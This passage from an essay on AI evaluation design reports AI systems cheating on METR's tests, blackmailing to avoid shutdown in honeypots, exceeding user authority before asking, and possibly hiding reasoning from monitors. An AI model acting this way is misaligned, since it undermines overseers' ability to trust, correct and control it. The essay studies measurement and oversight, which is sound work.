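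They have a good reply, which is that ImageNet could only select among methods that already existed. Neural networks were available in 2012 because a few researchers had kept working on them for decades while they were out of fashion. Benchmarks seem to help researchers choose between methods that already work, but help little in identifying which unfinished ones deserve more time. The historical cases support the claim that chasing scores can delay an idea, but they don't show how long the delays were or how often ideas were abandoned.

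### Why alignment may be different

Lotfi and colleagues think the risk is greater for alignment. Unlike whether a photograph contains a bird, whether a system is aligned or safe depends on standards that people dispute and keep revising. For example, several reasonable definitions of fairness can't all be satisfied at once. If the field adopts a benchmark too early, it may make rapid progress toward whichever definition caught on first. Mistakes would be especially hard to undo if regulators wrote that benchmark into law.

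This objection is stronger against some tests than others. People may disagree about what makes an answer politically neutral, but hardly anyone thinks an AI agent should blackmail an employee to avoid being shut down. The honeypots had a reasonably clear standard. Their weakness was that good conduct in one set of situations didn't carry over to others.

Lotfi and colleagues also make the broader argument, which doesn't depend on disputed values, that decades of experience suggest better scores on capability benchmarks usually accompany real progress, while nobody has established the same for alignment. The experiments support this. Neural networks ranked similarly on ImageNet and on very different photographs, whereas training methods that scored alike on Anthropic's honeypots differed on its wider assessment.

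Some of the most informative work on alignment has used purpose-built experiments, with no leaderboard. Diaz-Rodriguez recommends this approach for machine learning in general. A researcher states an idea, works out what pattern in a model's behaviour would follow from it, and designs a test to look for that pattern. Apollo Research and OpenAI's study of reward-seeking, which compared two copies of a model, worked this way.

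Such experiments are harder to compare and repeat than a standard benchmark. This makes the failed attempt to replicate that study on Olmo 3 hard to interpret. The 1987 speech contest results, which came from different recordings, were hard to interpret for the same reason.

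## How an evaluation designer can weigh the steering effect

A safety evaluator who worries about steering has to decide whether to build a test, who should see the results, and in what form. Showing the results only to a government agency can still alert it to a danger, while giving developers and investors little to react to. The hardest cases are tests of abilities such as autonomy, because the same result may alarm a regulator and attract an investor.

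### Starting from the danger

Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, said in Filan's interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* that its mission is to keep the world from being surprised by dangerous AI. Barnes starts with a story of how something very bad might happen and works backwards. If the story is that an AI system copies itself and runs without its owner's control, METR asks what the system would have to do, such as find computers to run on, and then writes tasks that resemble this. The most realistic task might take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars in computing, so METR looks for shorter, cheaper tasks and tries to keep track of what each simplification loses.

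Simplifying a test in this way also makes it easier to train on, as happened with SWE-bench's short repairs. An evaluator might keep a few long, expensive tasks that closely resemble the danger being tested for, and accept less precise results.

A designer who starts from the danger can also see who needs the results. If a model passes, somebody should be ready to tighten security, delay a release or change a law. If nobody would act on the results, the test can't do much to protect anyone, though it can still steer developers.

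### The case for publishing

Paul Christiano, who helped start the project that became METR, argued in 2023 that it should share more of what it learned about language models and agents, even if this attracted investment. Developers who underestimate a system take too few precautions. For example, they may protect it poorly against theft or wrongly assume that it can't tell a test from the real world. Governments also tend to respond to what AI systems can already do, so better information should lead to earlier and better policies.

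Christiano expected publishing results to speed up AI much less than it improved understanding. People who build language models know their strengths from daily use, so published results mostly inform outsiders. Companies were also already close to the limits of their chips, money and trained staff, so slightly more enthusiasm would make little difference. Christiano's "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times the harms.

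One part of the argument has held up poorly. Christiano thought progress in agents might even help safety, because agents then worked in small steps that people could read and judge. It seemed possible that they would become about as useful as people before they began seriously exploiting faults in their scoring. Critics replied that companies would instead train agents on final results. Companies have since done this with coding agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's tests. But the case for sharing doesn't depend on agents being safe, since people who think agents are dangerous have even more reason to want governments to know how capable they are.

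### Who learns more from the results

*Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore*, the essay that criticises METR's graph, treats AI risk as a market failure. AI companies, their investors and their suppliers profit from automation, while everyone else bears much of the risk. The essay argues that capability results help the first group more, since many people now use AI every day and already have a fair idea of what it can do, even if their impressions may be six months out of date. Governments also learn from the results, and the essay grants that they are probably better aligned with their citizens than companies are. It suggests that, on balance, publishing the results shifts power from the public to governments, investors and AI companies.

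Both sides agree that governments benefit. They disagree mainly about investors, and Christiano's argument is weak on this point. If published results mostly inform outsiders, those outsiders include investors, which is a reason to consider giving some results to governments without publishing them.

### A break-even example

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose there is a 5% chance that publishing a result persuades a government to start preparing 26 weeks earlier than it otherwise would. The expected gain is

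$$0.05 \times 26 = 1.3 \text{ weeks}.$$

If publication also brings the danger forward by more than 1.3 weeks, it does more harm than good. Suppose it brings the danger forward by two weeks, 1.5 because developers learn what to work on and 0.5 because investors provide more money. The net loss is then 0.7 weeks.

If the developers already run the same test privately, they learn nothing from the published result, so only the half week from investors remains. Governments still don't know the private results, so the gain stays at 1.3 weeks. The last row of the table assumes a confidential briefing creates less public pressure and has only a 3% chance of working.

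| Situation | Preparation gained (weeks) | Danger brought forward (weeks) | Net (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, developers don't have the test | 1.3 | 2.0 | −0.7 |
| Published, developers already run the test | 1.3 | 0.5 | +0.8 |
| Only governments see the results | 0.8 | 0 | +0.8 |

OpenAI and Google have their own measures of how long a task their models can complete, so METR's case is probably closer to the second row than the first. But a company that tests its own models may not know how its rivals' models perform, so publication can still speed up a race by showing the company that it is behind.

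The example also counts every week equally. Christiano guessed that a week would be worth about twice as much once AI systems were very powerful, because safety researchers would have the relevant systems to study. Christiano also guessed that speeding up progress on agents by a week now would slow later progress by about half a week, because developers would already have made the easy improvements. On those figures, the half week regained later is worth as much as the week lost now, so there is no net loss. Christiano considered it plausible that anything from zero to 0.9 weeks would be regained, and at zero the whole week would be lost.

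This reasoning relied on agents having received little investment by 2023. Companies now spend heavily on them, so less of the lost time is likely to be recovered. Each update to a well-known graph is also probably less likely than the last to change a government's mind, but investors may welcome every one. Publishing a first result can therefore be worthwhile even if publishing the tenth is not.

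### Limiting the effect, and what it costs

Private tasks keep developers from training on the exact questions, but make a test harder for outsiders to check. The independent audit of SWE-Bench Pro was possible because many of its problems were public. Secrecy can also favour some companies. Lotfi and colleagues cite research showing that undisclosed private testing benefited a handful of developers and distorted leaderboard rankings. An evaluator could publish a sample of the tasks and let an independent auditor inspect the rest, but would have to pay the auditor and accept some risk of leaks.

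Secrecy about evidence is a bigger problem than secrecy about questions. When evidence is redacted, as Anthropic did with much of METR's assessment of its AI research, readers have to trust an evaluator who may depend on the company for access. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide for AI companies, proposes splitting the report. Regulators would receive a confidential section on employees who might steal or misuse a model, while the section on misconduct by the AI would be more suitable for a public summary. This keeps sensitive details from rivals and still lets someone outside the company check them, if the regulator has staff who can.

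Evaluators can also stop short of ranking models and report only whether each one has reached a threshold that calls for a particular precaution. A company would then get no publicity for extra points, but readers couldn't see how close a model is to the threshold. Safety tests already lose a lot of detail this way. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, which hide how serious each failure is. Only 36 distinguish between levels of harm, and just 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels.

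Good thresholds are also hard to set. Barnes told Filan about a research engineer from Anthropic who scored nothing on a task meant to define a danger level, after spending the whole time on an ambitious idea that didn't work. A threshold can also give a company a reason to score just below it, if crossing it means taking burdensome precautions. Reporting results in broad bands would preserve some early warning, but companies could still aim to score just below the next band.

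Delaying publication makes results less useful to investors and rivals, but also to everyone else. In the example, if each week of delay takes away a week of preparation, a 13-week delay halves the expected gain to 0.65 weeks. Giving the results to governments immediately and to the public later would avoid much of this loss.

A ban on using the test for training is weaker than it sounds. It would have changed little with SWE-bench, because developers mostly trained on similar problems rather than the benchmark's own. It would also be hard to enforce, because companies rarely publish their training data. For alignment tests, evaluators could write one set of situations for training and a very different set for measurement. This doubles some of the work, but Anthropic's honeypot experiments suggest that the second set is essential.

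An evaluator can report conduct alongside capability. Andon Labs, for example, could add a column for lies to its Vending-Bench ranking. Someone would have to read the models' messages and decide what counts as a lie, which is slower than checking a bank balance. Separate columns are probably better than a combined score, in which a large enough profit could make up for any number of lies.

An evaluator could announce in advance when a test will end. After that date, the evaluator would stop reporting scores and publish the private tasks so that outsiders could check the old results. This would limit how long developers have a reason to train for the test. But it would break the trend line that makes a long-running test useful, since new tasks can change old models' scores, as METR found. Running the old and new tests together for a while would show how much of a change in scores comes from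 the new test rather than the models, but the evaluator would have to pay for both.

### Scoring people and AI together

An evaluator can also build a test that rewards an AI system for working well with a person. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, call for "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system solve a task together. They hope this will lead developers to build systems that help people instead of replacing them.

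A project page with a similar title, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, explains the design. The evaluator specifies who takes part, what the person and the model can see and do, and how to score the result. The performance of a team using model $i$ is

$$Y = f_i(K, L),$$

where $K$ is the amount of computing the model may use and $L$ is the number of minutes of human time. The evaluator also measures the person alone, $f_i(0, L)$, and the model alone, $f_i(K, 0)$. A further useful figure is how much each extra minute of human time adds. The lab is still preparing its own evaluations.

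A centaur score does not automatically discourage autonomy. Suppose a person scores 30 alone. Model A scores 60 alone and 65 with the person, while model B scores 40 alone and 64 with the person. Model A has the higher team score and improves the person's score more, even though the person adds only 5 points to what it scores alone. Ranking models by how much the person adds would favour model B, but it would also reward developers for making models worse at working alone.

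Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this problem in *CentaurEval* with coding tasks that need both a person and an AI. Some have vague requirements or put essential information in diagrams, and the tasks also include tedious work that takes a person a long time. Each of 45 students and recent graduates attempted two tasks with an AI coding assistant and two without. Claude Sonnet 4 working alone solved 0.67% of its tasks, people alone solved 18.89%, and people with AI solved 31.11%.

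The AI's near-zero score is weak evidence, because the team kept only tasks that leading models almost always failed. The comparison between people with and without AI is better evidence, though it amounts to 28 successes against 17 in 90 attempts each. The models date from mid-2025, and Luo and colleagues note that better agents may solve some of these tasks without help. They also hope their work will help others develop "truly autonomous coding agents". Developers could use a list of tasks that still need a person to decide what to automate next.

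There is some evidence that testing how well models assist others would reward different models than testing how well they do the work themselves. *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) compared models on seven work tasks, both by having each model do the task itself and by having it write advice for a weaker model that then did the task. On five of the seven tasks, the model that did the task best did not give the best advice. Advice often made the weaker model's work worse, and only one model's advice improved it on average. But the advice went to another AI model, and AI judges scored the work, so the ranking may not hold for advice to people.

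The main practical objection is cost. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* estimates that having engineers complete 50 one-hour tasks with AI would cost roughly $10,000 for each new model. That is less than ARC Prize spent on its standard run of GPT-6 Astra, so money alone needn't prevent an occasional test. But recruiting people and getting ethical approval take time, and developers want feedback on many versions of a model before they release one.

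Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, propose three tiers of testing. Developers would screen models with ordinary benchmarks, use AI stand-ins for people while improving how models and people work together, and test with real people only when a system is close to release. They accept that today's stand-ins probably don't capture people's fatigue, emotions and biases. A model trained with these stand-ins might learn to work well only with simulated people. They also reply to the objection that this is a job for specialists in human-computer interaction. That field has good measures of trust and mental effort, but they rely on surveys and trained observers, which don't suit a leaderboard with hundreds of entries.

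The high cost of centaur evaluations also limits how much they can steer development. Developers can run a SWE-bench repair task thousands of times a day, but they can't do that with a test that needs an engineer to take part. Centaur evaluations may therefore influence what companies advertise more than what they train their models to do.

### Testing whether an agent asks first

Tests of whether an agent consults people are cheaper, because a program can stand in for the person who answers. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) took coding and database tasks and removed three to five essential facts from each or made them unclear. The agent usually discovers a gap only after it has started work. It can then ask a simulated colleague, which answers only questions about those facts.

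Precision is the share of questions that are relevant, and recall is the share of gaps that the agent resolves. The main score combines them:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

An agent that resolves four of five gaps but asks 50 questions has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%, so it scores only 14.5%. An agent therefore can't score well by asking about everything. The table shows how often models from early 2026 completed a task in at least one of three attempts.

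| Model | Database tasks, facts given | Database tasks, must ask | Coding tasks, facts given | Coding tasks, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

Trinh and colleagues also trained an open model with 32 billion parameters, giving it 0.3 points for each relevant question and taking away 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. It also got a bonus at the end for the share of gaps it found. Leaving the bonus aside, a question is worth asking if it has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. After training, the model asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training only on database tasks also improved the model at coding tasks, and vice versa. This is good evidence that developers can train toward such a test and get a skill that carries over,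 at least between these two kinds of work.

But an agent that asks for missing facts may finish more jobs with less supervision and still not respect limits. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) separates asking for information from asking for permission. Ten models read 156 short scenarios, such as a request to clean up generated files, and judged whether an agent should go ahead with a proposed action. Many scenarios came in pairs that differed in one feature, such as whether the agent moved a file to the bin or deleted it permanently.

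Pochampally then wrote a crude rule that looked for risky words and for phrases about missing information. It matched the human labels more often than eight of the ten models did, but its answer changed in only 9 of 48 pairs. The comparison with the models isn't fair, because Pochampally wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios, but it shows how a developer could get a high score without teaching a model good judgement.

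All the models asked less often when doing the tasks with tools than when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear. The human labels also came from only three computer science students, who often disagreed. Still, the drop is a strong reason to test what agents do as well as what they recommend. Three of the models followed written rules about permission almost perfectly, so clear instructions may achieve more than training on ambiguous cases.

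The timing of an agent's questions also matters. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) found that agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of 6,864 runs. In 313 runs, the agent both exceeded its authority and asked the user something. In 68.4% of those, it asked only after its first unauthorised act. An evaluator who only counted questions would give these agents credit for consulting the user too late.

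Evaluators disagree about what should count as permission. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) counts neither approval sought after the act nor a question from the user. A developer who asks how to publish a new version of a program has not told the agent to publish it. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) is more lenient. It allows an agent to act on an assumption if the agent has checked the facts, the user has settled the point, or the agent tells the user while the act can still be undone. For example, the agent could cancel a restaurant booking and then mention that a second booking also matched the request.

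The strict standard will favour agents that interrupt users more often, while the lenient one will favour agents that act first when mistakes are easy to reverse. Customers will probably prefer the lenient standard. That standard could still be safe for restaurant bookings, but it depends on the agent correctly judging what can be undone.

### Readable reasoning as a goal

Reading a model's written reasoning can help people notice a bad plan before the model acts on it. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* praises METR's tests of "monitorability", which measure how well an overseer can catch bad plans this way. It argues that they are a better target than the time horizon graph because a developer who tries to score well on them will be trying to make AI easier to oversee.

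In a simple version of such a test, an agent would do an ordinary task, and in some runs it would also have a hidden second job. A monitor would read the agent's reasoning and flag the runs that seemed to include a hidden job. The score would be the share of hidden jobs the monitor caught at a fixed false-alarm rate.

The score would depend heavily on the tasks. In the debate that followed Christiano's 2023 argument, one critic pointed out that models can answer most questions correctly without writing out their reasoning, and need to do so only for the hardest. If the hidden job is easy, the reasoning may contain no trace of it, so an evaluator should choose jobs that the model can't do without writing out the steps. Others replied that models are still poor at chaining several steps silently, so their written reasoning would be informative. As models improve, they may be able to do more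 without writing it down.

Training directly on the score could also backfire. If a developer rewarded a model whenever its reasoning looked harmless, the model might learn to write harmless-looking text without changing its behaviour. The critic expected that models could learn to hide information in their reasoning if training rewarded it, although early experiments suggested that rewording the text could remove much of that information. An evaluator could instead reward accurate detection, which would favour reasoning that reveals misconduct as well as good conduct. It would still be sensible to keep some monitors and hidden jobs out of training, as with honeypots.

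### Tests named in laws and company policies

A law that names a particular test could keep developers working toward it long after it stops being useful. But the main rules on advanced AI seem to leave the choice of test open. Delaney and colleagues compare California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The two American laws require companies to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it, but set no minimum standard for the plan. The European code requires companies that sign it to assess certain sources of risk, including a model's ability to automate AI research.

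These rules therefore direct attention to particular dangers without specifying test questions. Company policies can be more specific, but a company can drop a test fairly quickly when it is no longer useful, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified, while a legislature might take years.

If companies choose which tests to report, they can pick ones that make their models look safe. Delaney and colleagues want more consistent reports that people can compare across companies. They suggest including results from tests of software engineering and AI research, as well as honeypots, security tests and records of actual misconduct. If regulators and companies adopted this list, developers could have another reason to run the same few tests. A high score on AI research might also bring closer scrutiny, which could give some companies a reason to understate what their models can do.

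Rules could avoid some of these problems by specifying the danger and the quality of evidence required, such as checks by an independent evaluator with access to the full results. Regulators could then keep a separate list of acceptable tests and review it every year. Companies would be less certain what to prepare for, and regulators would need enough expertise to recognize when a test is no longer useful.
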